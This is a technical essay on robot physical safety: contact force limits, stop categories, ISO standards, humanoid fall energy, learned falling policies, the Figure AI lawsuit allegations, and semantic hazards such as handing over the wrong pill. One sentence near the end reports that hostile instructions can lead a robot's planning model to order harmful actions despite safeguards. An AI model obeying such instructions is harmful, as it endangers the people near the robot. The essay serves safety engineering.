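A robot that stops at every light touch gets little done, so some designs vary the skin's sensitivity. In *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), the threshold depends on the speed or effective mass of the link. The slowest reaction took 0.29 seconds, but slow reactions occurred in gentle contacts, with an average estimated force of 60 N when the robot took more than 0.2 seconds to react.

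### One collision in milliseconds

Suppose the dish-stacking arm, with a reflected mass of 4 kg, hits a clamped hand at 0.51 m/s. The table combines forces from the two-mass model, which leaves out any push from the motors, with reaction times from real robots. *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots by Kinetostatic Analysis, Impedance Control* (2023) provides the detection times, from tests on a robot in which several legs move one platform. That robot hit a soft traffic cone, so a stiffer hand would probably trigger detection sooner.

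| Time after contact | Event | Force on the hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | The tissue has compressed by half a millimetre | 38 N |
| 9 ms | Fastest detection in the traffic-cone tests | 264 N |
| 11 ms | First force peak | 280 N |
| 58 ms | Slowest detection in those tests | Depends on the motors |
| 100 ms | The robot used by Thumm and colleagues has reacted | Depends on the motors |
| 300 ms | Longest stopping time under the UR10e's stricter preset | Depends on the motors and brakes |
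| 500 ms | The standard's limit for a hand falls from 280 to 140 N | Depends on the motors and brakes |

*Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* (2015) describes a heavy wheeled robot that was slower still, taking 105 ms to detect a collision at 0.22 m/s.

Faster detection would have limited benefit, because the motors also need time to slow the arm. If they brake with 100 N from the instant of contact, the model still gives a peak force of 197 N. If braking begins after 5 ms, the peak is 251 N. After 10 ms it is 278 N, almost the same as with no braking.

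Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2007), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, concluded from their crash tests that no contact detection is quick enough to soften a fast, rigid impact. They simulated a 2,350 kg robot hitting a trapped upper jaw at 2 m/s and then braking as hard as it could. The force reached 23.6 kN, about 36 times what they assumed the bone could bear.

Padding gives the robot more time to stop. At 0.3 m/s, an arm needs at least 53 ms to flatten a pad that can compress by 16 mm, and a sensor in the pad can trigger the stop as soon as compression begins. Svarny and colleagues measured peak forces of nearly 400 N on an unpadded KUKA LBR iiwa, even though its joint torque sensors triggered the hardest available stop.

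Stopping is much more useful against sustained pressing. In *Safe Robot Reflexes*, Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues write that most real injuries, and especially deaths, come from this later phase.

Contact detection helps most when the arm is almost straight, which is when it can press hardest. Haddadin and colleagues calculated when a slowly moving lightweight arm could break a person's trapped upper jaw. Without contact detection, the danger began more than 27 cm before the arm was fully straight. With detection triggered at 5% of the maximum joint torque, it began about 2 cm before. The second figure assumes perfect detection and an instant stop.

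### Why a person can stay trapped

A stop leaves the arm where it is, so a hand squeezed against the worktop stays squeezed. Machine-safety standards define three main categories of stop, none of which requires the arm to move back. Category 0 cuts the power at once and applies the brakes. Category 1 slows the robot under control and then cuts the power. Category 2 also slows the robot under control, but leaves the power on and checks that the robot stays still.

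In the padding tests, the KUKA iiwa stayed where it had hit instead of bouncing back as the UR10e did. Svarny and colleagues found that the iiwa could then press with more than the 140 N the standard allows, even with a pad.

A robot can instead go limp, so that its motors only cancel gravity, or actively move back. *Reacting to Contact* gives a formula for the second case. If the robot starts from rest and accelerates away at a, the force falls from its initial value F_s as

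F = F_s − ½·k·a·t²

If a robot presses with 140 N on a hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm, accelerating away at 5 m/s² would end the contact in 27 ms.

*Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) compares moving back with going limp as reactions to contact. Only moving back fully released a clamped object, but going limp ended an ordinary collision 40 ms sooner. A neural network used to recognise clamping was right 80% of the time.

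A robot that moves back may not release the person completely. In one test in *SafePR* (2025), the force on the clamped object fell and then rose again, and the clamping lasted 300 ms in all. The force might not have stayed low long enough for a person to pull free, although the forces in all 72 experiments stayed within the standard's limits.

Moving back can also cause a second collision with someone behind the arm. Vorndamme and colleagues therefore argue for choosing the reaction to fit the situation, but current standards recognise only stopping. Stopping can also be dangerous if the robot has to keep its balance.

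### Making the limit reliable

The computer that runs a learned policy is a poor place to enforce a safety limit, because its software is complicated and developers update it often. A crash or a bad update could disable the limit along with the policy. Engineers therefore put the limit in a separate safety controller, which runs a small, fixed program, reads the joint sensors itself and can cut the motor power. The policy's computer can request a movement but should not be able to change the limit.

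The safety controller can fail too, so it usually has two channels. Each channel measures and calculates the arm's speed, and the robot stops if the results disagree. AIRSKIN's pads similarly act as switches in two safety circuits and signal a stop when they open. A punctured pad loses pressure, which also triggers a stop.

Two channels don't protect against an error they share. If someone enters the wrong tool mass and both channels use it, both will calculate the same wrong energy.

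The standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e. Level d requires an average probability of dangerous failure between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one failure in one to ten million hours. If 10,000 household robots each ran for 1,000 hours a year, the fleet would have between one and ten dangerous failures a year. A dangerous failure is one that would stop the protection from working when needed, so someone gets hurt only if the policy also makes a harmful movement before anyone notices the fault.

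Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 requires level d for most robots. The standard accepts level b, which allows up to ten times as many failures, for arms that weigh at most 10 kg, push with at most 50 N and move at no more than 0.25 m/s. The dish-stacking arm exceeds that speed, so by this standard it would need level d.

Many of the energy and distance filters described earlier are research software, and a mathematical proof doesn't give them a performance level. The cameras, computers and mass models they use would also need the required reliability. Vorndamme and colleagues state that their method assumes suitably rated sensor data and control actions.

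### Measuring force and pressure

A reliable controller can still enforce the wrong limit, so engineers also measure the force and pressure the robot exerts on contact. They let it hit a spring-mounted plate covered with a soft layer that imitates skin and flesh. The spring's compression gives the force. A thin film of sensors on the soft layer shows how the load is distributed, which gives the peak pressure.

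For the back of the hand, Svarny and colleagues used a measuring device with a 75 N/mm spring. It measured forces from 20 to 500 N with a certified error of up to 3 N. It took 1,000 readings a second for five seconds, long enough to record both the first peak and the pressing that follows.

The spring must be as stiff as the body part it represents because the force depends on stiffness as well as speed. In the two-mass model, a device with half the body part's stiffness reads 29% too low, so an engineer who relied on it would approve too high a speed.

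Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) examined the stiffness values in ISO/TS 15066, which came from the same literature survey as the standard's provisional limits and which nobody had verified experimentally. Their study, *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, is a joint report by the Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg and IFA, the German accident insurers' research institute.

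They plotted force against tissue deformation for the 2015 to 2019 impact tests on volunteers. The force typically rose slowly at first, then the curve became steeper and nearly straight. The table compares the slope of the steep section with the standard's values. The last column is calculated with the two-mass model, assuming that the device and the body part each behave like a simple spring.

| Body part | Stiffness in the standard (N/mm) | Measured stiffness (N/mm) | Device force compared with force on the body |
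|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 150 | 233 | 20% too low |
| Pelvic bone | 25 | 78 | 43% too low |
| Shin | 60 | 144 | 35% too low |
| Back of the hand | 75 | 48 | 25% too high |
| Calf | 60 | 15 | Twice as high |
| Abdomen | 10 | 1.7 | 2.4 times as high |

The real errors would differ because the calculation leaves out the soft first section of each curve, but the pattern matters for safety. The standard's values understate the stiffness of bony places, so a robot can pass the test and still hit a shin too hard. They overstate the stiffness of the calf and abdomen, which slows the robot unnecessarily.

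The soft layer also lowers the device's stiffness. When Behrens and Zimmermann pressed a small probe against a 75 N/mm spring with the layer they recommend, the combined stiffness was 47.5 N/mm, almost exactly that of the back of the hand. The stiffest spring they considered, at 150 N/mm, gave a combined stiffness of 74 N/mm, much lower than that of the forehead. A larger contact area would make the layer stiffer, but the device would still be softer than 150 N/mm.

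A softer layer would match the first section of the curves better, but the pressure film on it would wrinkle and show false peaks. Behrens and Zimmermann therefore accept a fairly hard layer and describe any such device as an inaccurate surrogate for a person. The data behind their values came from a small, hard probe, and they scaled the curves up to represent blunt contact by assuming that pain depends on how far the tissue deforms.

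They warn that adopting the newer pain limits while keeping the old stiffness values would make the tests give incorrect results and could put workers at serious risk. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 avoided this mismatch only by keeping the old limits.

### Changes that void a validated limit

A measurement applies to the robot as it was on the day of the test. Several ordinary changes can make the result invalid without any visible sign:

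- A new tool can have a sharper edge, which raises the pressure even if the force stays the same.
- A heavier payload increases the energy at a given speed. If the controller doesn't know about a 2 kg pan, the pan's weight also looks like a 20 N contact. Someone may then make the detection less sensitive to stop the false alarms.
- A different safety preset changes how the robot reacts. With pads that triggered an ordinary stop, the UR10e's peak force in clamped contact was about a third higher under the looser preset than under the stricter one.
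- A replacement pad may cushion less. On the UR10e, a newer type of pad with no stop signal lowered the force more than an older type that triggered a stop.
- A new shelf or table can turn free contact into clamped contact.

An extra protection can increase peak forces. When Svarny and colleagues connected the KUKA iiwa's pad to one type of stop and its torque monitoring to another, some peak forces were higher than with the pad's stop signal disconnected.

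The new ISO 10218 addresses one of these problems by requiring a checksum, a short code calculated from the safety settings. If a setting changes, the code no longer matches the one on record. But the checksum doesn't detect changes outside those settings, such as a knife in the gripper.

### What ISO 10218:2025 requires

Only a whole application can count as collaborative, so a company can't assume that a certified arm is safe for every task. The integrator, who combines the arm with its tool, workpiece and program, has to assess the risks and validate the result.

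The table gives the main parts of ISO 10218-2:2025 that concern contact and separation, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

| Part | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5.14.6 | Power and force limiting | Binding |
| Section 6.3.3 | Measuring force and pressure on contact | Binding |
| Annex C | Minimum performance levels for safety functions | Binding |
| Annex L | Separation distances | Binding |
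| Annex H | Methods of verifying each requirement | Informative |
| Annex M | Body-region limits | Informative |
| Annex N | How to carry out the measurements | Informative |

An integrator has to measure contact forces and pressures. They could use another method or other limits, but would presumably have to justify them.

The risk assessment must also cover 22 kinds of task, from commissioning to disposal, up from 10 in the previous edition. The instruction handbook must give the effective masses, contact areas and limits used. The integrator must assess cyber threats, because an intruder who can change the safety settings can remove the limit.

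### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that changes to the EU AI Act's timetable don't delay the regulation, and that the ISO standard for balancing industrial robots had not yet been published.

The regulation has special rules for safety functions that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers can't certify these functions alone and need an independent body to assess them. For autonomous machines with such behaviour, the control system must not cause actions outside the machine's defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. The system must also make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep these data for a year.

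Whether the dish-stacking arm falls under the stricter procedure depends largely on which part learns. If a conventional controller enforces a fixed speed cap, the cap isn't a learned safety function, even though the policy is a neural network. A filter that relies on a learned person detector could fall under the procedure. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a network that stops learning before sale. This legal distinction gives manufacturers another reason to keep the backstop simple and separate from the policy.

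### Validating a robot that invents its tasks

Task-by-task validation only works if the tasks are known in advance, and a household robot with a learned policy may receive an instruction that nobody has tested, such as clearing broken glass from the floor. In ISO 10218's terms, each new combination of object, movement and place could be a new application, and the robot's owner could be acting as its integrator without knowing it.

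According to Vorndamme and colleagues, certification requires a risk assessment for the particular task and setup, and current rules treat unforeseen events as invalid operation. A policy that generates its own movements makes such events a normal part of the robot's work.

Testing more combinations soon becomes impractical. Kirschner and colleagues' estimate works out to 50 minutes per combination of contact point and body part. At that rate, testing 100 household objects with ten contact points each against five body parts would take about 4,200 hours, or two years of full-time work. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that simulations could find the most dangerous contacts and reduce the number of physical tests, but someone would still have to specify what to simulate.

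Vorndamme and colleagues propose sorting collisions into classes and testing a suitable reaction for each. A few experiments then cover many individual collisions, though engineers still derive the relevant classes from a known task. For interrupted tasks, Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends withdrawing the robot's permission to act at random moments and comparing its behaviour with an approved plan. Such tests can reveal unexpected problems but cover only a sample of what the policy might do.

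A more promising approach is to validate the limits instead of the tasks. Thumm and colleagues' shield checks the robot's energy in every control cycle, so it doesn't need to know the path beforehand. Engineers could measure the worst contacts within a fixed range of speeds, postures and payloads, then have the safety controller keep the robot inside that range. The evidence would remain valid for a new task or a retrained policy, as long as the robot stayed within the tested conditions.

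The hardest condition to enforce is the limit on what the robot may hold. The robot can weigh an object with its joint torque sensors and reject anything too heavy, but it can't measure sharpness that way. If the tested range has to include any object in the kitchen, the energy limit must be low enough for a sharp corner hitting a clamped hand. That would restrict the dish-stacking arm to 0.1 m/s, so it would need ten seconds to move a plate one metre. A faster robot would need either a gripper that can pick up only approved objects or a reliable way to recognise dangerous ones, and relying on recognition would again make safety depend on perception.

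## Robots that fall, carry heavy loads or drive

The limits described so far suit an arm bolted to a worktop. If the arm belongs to a walking humanoid, the robot also has energy because of its height. With a mass of 60 kg and its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor, that energy is

E = m·g·h = 60 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 530 J

This is about a thousand times the 0.52 J that brings a clamped hand to the standard's limit of 280 N. After a fall, the robot's centre of mass would still be perhaps 10 cm above the floor, so the fall would release about 470 J. If a tenth of that went into someone's forehead, it would exceed the 37 J at which foreheads have fractured in tests.

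This energy depends only on the robot's weight and height, so no controller can remove it while the robot stands. If the robot tips over like a uniform rod 1.8 m long, it has 0.52 J of kinetic energy after leaning 2.5 degrees and 71 J after 30 degrees, and its head hits the floor at 7.3 m/s.

The motors often can't stop a fall, because feet can push on the floor but can't pull on it. If the toes reach 15 cm in front of the centre of mass, the ankles alone can't hold the robot up once it leans more than about 9 degrees, and it has to take a step or grab something. Gravity can therefore raise the whole robot's kinetic energy above a low cap whatever the motors do, so such a cap isn't an invariant.

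Such a cap would also make falls more likely. A 5 kg leg that swings forward at 3 m/s to catch the robot has more than 22 J of kinetic energy, so a filter that enforced a 0.52 J limit would block the step. It would also block ordinary walking, since a 60 kg robot moving at 1 m/s has 30 J. An engineer can still cap the energy of the arms separately.

### Why cutting the power is not a safe stop

When a factory arm loses power, its brakes hold it still, so engineers treat standing still without power as the safe state. A balancing robot has no such state while upright. ISO's draft standard for these machines covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) notes that this instability complicates even switching a humanoid off in an emergency.

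A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, which lets the robot collapse. If it falls like the rod and is already leaning 5 degrees, it reaches the floor in about 1.3 seconds. Someone who presses a stop button on the robot's body is standing where it may land.

Applying brakes in every joint would make the robot rigid. With the same 15 cm between its centre of mass and its toes, a steady push of about 70 N at chest height would then tip it over. A category 2 stop keeps the motors on so that the robot can continue to balance, but this helps only if the balance controller is working, and on many humanoids that controller is itself a learned policy.

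### Sitting down, keeping away and building smaller

The closest substitute for a safe state is to sit or kneel under control and then cut the power, which is a category 1 stop. Lowering the centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.4 m removes about 290 J of potential energy. If this takes one second, the motors must absorb an average of about 290 W.

For the second it takes to sit down, the robot needs power, working motors and joint sensors, and a balance controller that engineers trust more than the policy. Sitting down doesn't help if a knee motor has failed. The robot also needs a clear patch of floor. It weighs nearly 590 N, more than four times the ISO limit for sustained pressing on a hand, so it could injure a child's hand even by kneeling on it slowly.

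Keeping people away works even if the robot collapses, but it takes a lot of room. A falling 1.8 m robot can hit anything within 1.8 m of its feet, or further if its arms are above its head. During a 1.3-second fall, someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers another 2 m. The robot would need almost 4 m of clear space on every side, which factories can provide more easily than homes, where few kitchens are that large. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working outside safety cages within 18 months, although the standards for this are not ready.

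Making the robot smaller reduces its energy sharply. If a designer halves every dimension and keeps the same materials, the mass falls to an eighth and the height to a half, so the energy falls to a sixteenth, or 33 J. But to get down to 0.52 J, the robot would have to be 32 cm tall and weigh a third of a kilogram, which is too small to stack dishes.

A wide wheeled base is often more practical than legs, although it can't climb stairs. If the centre of mass stays well inside the base, the robot remains upright without power and can simply stop.

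### Teaching a robot to fall

A robot that can't avoid falling can still control how it lands. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two neural networks for the Unitree G1, a research humanoid. One monitors the robot's tilt and joint movements to predict when a fall has become unavoidable. The other then takes over from the walking policy and controls the landing. For training, they simulated 81,920 walks with disturbances such as pushes, slips, trips and sensor errors.

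The table shows results from more than 5,000 simulated falls.

| What the robot does as it falls | Average peak contact force | Contact with head or hands |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps running its walking policy | 4,036 N | 99% |
| Holds a standing pose | 3,132 N | 82% |
| Lets its joints give way against damping | 3,138 N | 56% |
| Uses the learned landing | 1,279 N | 0.7% |

Going completely limp seems bad for the robot as well. In a comparison on the same type of robot, *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) found the highest accelerations and joint forces when the motors produced no torque.

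The improvement was smaller on the real G1. Meng and colleagues pushed it, tripped it while it ran at 3 m/s and made it step off a 30 cm platform. They report a peak impulse over 100 ms of 286 N·s with the learned landing and 367 N·s with damped joints, a reduction of 22%. The absolute values look too high for these falls, because the G1 weighs about 35 kg and 286 N·s would change its speed by about 8 m/s. The percentage is probably more reliable.

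The learned landing protects the robot but might make a fall worse for someone nearby. In training, Meng and colleagues penalised contact with the head and hands a thousand times as heavily as contact with the shins and shoulders, because the head and hands are expensive and important to the robot's function. The torso, thighs and elbows had the lowest penalty, so the robot learned to brace itself with its elbows, which could injure a person they landed on. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a robot that learned to form a triangle with its arm and spread its legs. Spreading the legs lowers the centre of mass but could also widen the area in which the robot hits someone.

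A policy could instead learn to fall away from people, but this protection would depend on perception.

The warning is also too short for most people to move out of the way. The predictor detected falls an average of 0.41 seconds before impact. Someone who reacted instantly and moved at 1.6 m/s would cover only 66 cm in that time. A more sensitive version gave 0.70 seconds of warning but raised false alarms from 0.06% to 0.16% of stable moments.

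False alarms matter because they make the robot throw itself to the floor. The predictor runs 50 times a second, so at a rate of 0.06%, evenly spread errors would cause a needless fall about every half minute. Normal walking should cause fewer, since the test data contained many disturbances. The real robot had no false alarms in the controlled push tests, but a household robot would still have to be tested over many hours of ordinary use. Meng and colleagues say their system works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, so it doesn't yet cover stairs.

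### Padding a whole humanoid

*Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* tests a material that is soft in normal use and stiffens under a sudden blow. The researchers dropped a 5 kg weight from 1 m onto a force sensor. The peak force was 86.8 kN without padding, 25.8 kN with 6 mm of the material and 11.2 kN with 12 mm. Even 11.2 kN is about four times the force at which foreheads have fractured, though a head would yield more than the test stand did.

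A 42 kg humanoid suffered severe damage after one or two dynamic falls without the padding, but survived more than 30 falls in a row with it. In separate tests, the padded robot survived a fall down a long staircase and a drop from a second-storey platform.

Padding also lowered the peak pressure the robot put on its surroundings. In a push-down test, the peak pressure on the floor fell from 122.8 to 71.6 MPa. When the robot's arm struck a punching bag, the peak fell from 19.4 to 8.0 MPa.

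One megapascal is 100 N/cm², so the padded arm still exerted 800 N/cm² on the bag, about twice the ISO transient limit for the back of a hand. The pressure on the floor was about 19 times that limit. A floor is much harder than a person, so the pressure on someone under the robot would be lower, but the floor test doesn't measure how much lower.

### What a fall might do to a person

Neither the padding study nor Meng and colleagues tested a humanoid falling onto a person or a crash-test dummy, and such tests seem to be rare. Their results therefore show how to reduce damage to the robot and the floor, but not how badly a falling robot would injure someone.

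*Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* describes experiments in which a 200 kg mobile robot drove at 2 and 6 km/h into a child dummy fixed to a wall. Its kinetic energy was about 31 J at the lower speed and 278 J at the higher. The higher figure is about half the gravitational energy of the standing 60 kg humanoid, so the tests cover a relevant range of energies, but a rolling base hits a different part of the body from a falling torso.

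*A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes dummy tests with service robots and personal mobility devices. The analysis predicted severe head injuries when the person hit the ground after the initial collision. The researchers suggested softer materials or a lower speed difference at impact.

*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events involving humanoids into 12 types. The most common is a robot falling onto a person (18 events), followed by strikes from an arm or the torso (15). The types also include startled people and navigation conflicts, so the figures are not a count of injuries.

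The list gives a rough idea of how much contact limits could cover. Of its 126 events, 37 are strikes from arms, torsos or legs, or crushing during handovers. Another 46 are falls onto people, dropped objects, harm from tools or unstable shared carrying, and a cap on the arm's own motion would do little about most of those.

### The claims about Figure's robot

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a US federal court on 21 November 2025. He alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

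Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes Gruendel's complaint on impact tests in July 2025. He alleges that the robot moved at "super-human speed" and produced twenty times the force at which pain begins. By his calculation, this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator beside an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door.

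According to Kalil in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, the lawsuit also alleges that a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head and that Figure dropped a certification for its emergency stop.

A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and called his allegations "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court".

The alleged force, twice the 2 to 3 kN at which foreheads have fractured, would be 4 to 6 kN, which is physically plausible. With the standard's forehead stiffness of 150 N/mm, the two-mass model gives that force when an arm with a reflected mass of 4 kg hits a clamped head at about 5 to 8 m/s. The hands of 1X's NEO can reach such a speed. However, if Gruendel measured the force on a rigid device, the danger to a person who is free to move would be lower.

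If the allegations about the punch and the impact tests are true, a cap on the arm's speed or energy could have made such blows weaker, but it would not protect people if the same robot fell over.

### Where the humanoid standards stand

The main standard in preparation is ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots that have to balance, whether on legs or wheels. ISO had no safety standard for such robots, published or in development, when it proposed this one. Development began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project begun in January 2026 to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European standard.

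In June 2026, ISO listed the text as a committee draft at stage 30.20, so committee members were still commenting on it. A wider vote and final approval normally follow. In September, Le Fil Robotique reported that ISO had announced no publication date for the text and had published none of its five texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots. The EU's Machinery Regulation may therefore take effect before manufacturers have a dedicated standard for walking humanoids.

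Even after publication, ISO 25785-1 won't cover a humanoid that stacks dishes at home. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out robots that a person drives entirely by remote control. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and a later Part 2 will cover its integration into applications. For household robots, ISO refers to ISO 13482, the standard for service robots. According to Le Fil Robotique, a new edition of that standard was in final approval in September.

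In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a 2025 talk for the standards organisation ASTM, Prather argues that existing standards overlook dynamic stability and untrained users. A study group at the engineering association IEEE wants measurable criteria for stability and tests of how robots behave when they fall, according to The Robot Report. Such tests would be more useful for households if they also measured the load on a person underneath the robot.

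China has the largest standards plan. A government draft, published for comment in August 2026, sets a 2028 target of at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots, with safety governance among the subjects (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). The draft doesn't yet set any force or energy limits for falls.

### Heavy loads and vehicles

A heavy load causes some of the same problems even if the robot can't fall over. NEO can lift 70 kg, and a load that heavy dropped from 1 m would hit the floor with nearly 690 J of kinetic energy.

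A heavy load can injure someone even when it moves slowly. If a robot lowers a 100 kg load onto a hand and leaves it there, the load presses with about 980 N, seven times the limit for sustained pressing. A limit on motor force can't prevent this, because the force comes from gravity. The robot has to stop before it traps the hand, or lift the load again, and both require working sensors and motors.

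Vehicles exceed contact limits by an even wider margin. A 1,500 kg car at 30 km/h has about 52 kJ of kinetic energy. A pedestrian who is free to move absorbs only part of it, about 2.5 kJ for a 75 kg person under the two-mass model. To keep its total kinetic energy at 0.52 J, the car would have to travel at 2.6 cm/s. Crumple zones and softer bonnets can reduce injuries, but only separation can protect people from an impact of this size.

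### Which machines contact limits can cover

For a whole machine, the useful test is what it can do to a person after its power and software have both failed. An engineer can add up the energy it could still release:

E_motion + E_springs + E_height ≤ E_limit

E_height includes the machine and its load only if they can fall when the power is off. A brake that closes by itself or a wide base can hold them up. E_limit is the limit for the worst possible contact, including the sharpest object and the most sensitive body part. The machine must also come to rest without pressing on anyone harder than the limit for sustained contact allows.

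The table compares the energy of several machines with the 0.52 J limit for blunt contact with a clamped hand. Fauna's Sprout is assumed to have its centre of mass at half its height.

| Machine or load | Energy it could still release | Multiple of 0.52 J |
|---|---|---|
| Dish-stacking arm at 0.51 m/s, with brakes | 0.52 J | 1 |
| Sprout, standing | 120 J | 230 |
| 200 kg wheeled robot at 6 km/h | 280 J | 530 |
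| 60 kg humanoid, standing | 530 J | 1,000 |
| 70 kg load, 1 m above the floor | 690 J | 1,300 |
| 1,500 kg car at 30 km/h | 52,000 J | 100,000 |

Contact limits can serve as a backstop for a whole machine only if the machine passes both parts of the test. A light arm on a fixed base can pass if its brakes hold and the engineer controls what it carries. An adult-sized humanoid can't pass while standing. Limits on its arms are still worth having, but people also need to stay out of the area where it could fall.

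## Harm that needs little force

The dish-stacking arm can pass the test for contact limits if its brakes hold and it carries only approved objects, but it could still hand someone the wrong pills, leave a burner on or park in front of the only door. These are behavioural hazards, and accidents of this kind are common in homes. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites US figures of 62 million injuries and nearly 250,000 preventable deaths in 2023. Typically more than half of such deaths happen at home, and the leading causes are falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning. The figures describe ordinary accidents, but a household robot would handle the same medicines and cookware.

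### Three ways around an energy cap

Some behavioural hazards stay within a cap because the robot applies a small force to a very small area. Suppose the arm draws a kitchen knife across someone's hand at 1 cm/s while pressing with 10 N. At that speed the 4 kg arm has 0.0002 J of kinetic energy, far below any cap discussed so far. But if 2 cm of the blade touches the skin and its edge is 0.01 mm wide, the pressure is 5,000 N/cm², about 26 times the ISO limit for pinching the back of a hand. The 0.02 J limit for sharp corners would not prevent the cut either, because it covers only the energy of an impact, and in a slow cut the motors supply the energy as the blade moves.

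In other cases, the robot releases energy from somewhere else, such as a stove, a kettle or a person's height above the floor. In a third group, the harm doesn't involve mechanical energy. The table gives rough calculated values for all three groups.

| Action | Energy the robot supplies | What does the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a needle 5 mm into skin with 1 N | 0.005 J | The robot's own force, on a tiny area |
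| Turning a stove knob | 0.16 J | A 2 kW burner, which gives off 2,000 J every second |
| Tipping over a mug of hot water | 0.06 J | Up to 63,000 J of heat as the water cools to skin temperature |
| Pushing an unsteady person backwards | 0.8 J | A fall that releases about 470 J |
| Handing over the wrong pill | 0.005 J | The drug |
| Blocking a doorway during a fire | 0 J | The fire |

The push involves contact that the standards do cover. Suppose a 60 kg person is standing stiffly with their heels 5 cm behind their centre of mass. A steady push of about 23 N at chest height tips them over backwards unless they step back, which some older people can't do quickly enough. The Fraunhofer team's proposed pinching limit for the breastbone is 80 N, so the push probably wouldn't hurt. An energy tank holding only 0.52 J would run out before the person tipped over, but a tank that small also stops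 the robot from wiping a worktop.

*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts household dangers by the type of damage: blunt injury, cutting and piercing, injury from heat, electricity or chemicals, and damage to property. Sorting them by why the cap doesn't prevent them is more useful for designing a backstop. A limit on tools might prevent the needle injury, and keeping the robot away from the stove might prevent a fire, but no limit on the robot's motion would help with the pill.

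### Two pills, one motion

Suppose the arm takes a half-gram tablet from a tray and places it in someone's palm. On Monday the tablet is that person's blood-pressure medicine. On Tuesday it is a tablet of the same size and weight that was meant for someone else in the household and reacts dangerously with the first person's other drugs. On both days the arm follows the same path at the same speed and touches the palm with the same force.

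Let q stand for the positions of the joints over time and F for the contact force over time. Any limit on speed, force, energy, power or impulse comes down to calculating some number L from these two records and allowing the movement if

L(q, F) ≤ L_max

Since q and F are the same on both days, so is L. Any value of L_max therefore either allows both deliveries or blocks both. A limit strict enough to block the wrong pill also blocks the right one, which the person may need. The same is true of every invariant defined by the arm's positions and velocities, because the arm passes through the same states on both days.

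Real tablets usually differ by a few milligrams, so a sensitive scale in the gripper might tell them apart. But this would only identify the tablet, and the robot would still need a list of who takes what. Even a correctly identified tablet may be dangerous at nine o'clock if the person already took their dose at eight, and the robot could not detect that from the tablet or the movement.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar et al., 2025) uses the term "semantic safety" for the many common-sense rules of this kind, which are hard to list in full. One example is that a robot mustn't serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. Another is that an instruction to pick up a chainsaw and cut off a table leg may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes a robot about to wipe a sink with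 a wet sponge, which is an ordinary chore unless there is an electric blender in the sink.

Physical limits do even less to prevent harm through inaction, because a robot that stands still while someone chokes stays within every speed, force and energy limit. Sermanet and colleagues' test questions include a school custodian who leaves a freshly mopped hallway without putting up a warning sign, and a robot chef that leaves the kitchen with the stove on.

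Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) reports that hostile instructions can also lead the model that plans a robot's actions to order harmful ones, despite the developer's safeguards. Carrying out such an order may require only slow, gentle movements.

### Limits on tools, heat, spills and places

Engineers could limit more than the arm's motion. Jindal and colleagues list several kinds of limits, including limits on temperature, on where the robot may move and on which objects it may handle. Some of these can be as independent of the policy as a speed cap, but only if the robot applies them to everything it does. To relax a limit for useful work, the robot has to recognise what it is holding or what is around it.

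Tool shape is the simplest example. Treating everything in the gripper as sharp would slow the arm to 0.1 m/s, as calculated earlier. To move a sponge faster than a knife, the robot must tell them apart. It must also detect how the knife lies in the gripper, since a knife held by the blade presents its handle to the person.

A sensor can measure surface temperature, but a limit on it would miss some dangerous objects. A robot that refused to hold anything with a surface above 45 °C could still pick up a well-insulated flask of boiling water, or a hot pan by its cool handle. Jindal and colleagues therefore expect a robot to infer temperature from visible signs such as steam or frost. A limit that covered every hot object would also rule out cooking. The robot has to recognise people too, because it can usually hand a cup of coffee to an adult but shouldn't hand one to a toddler.

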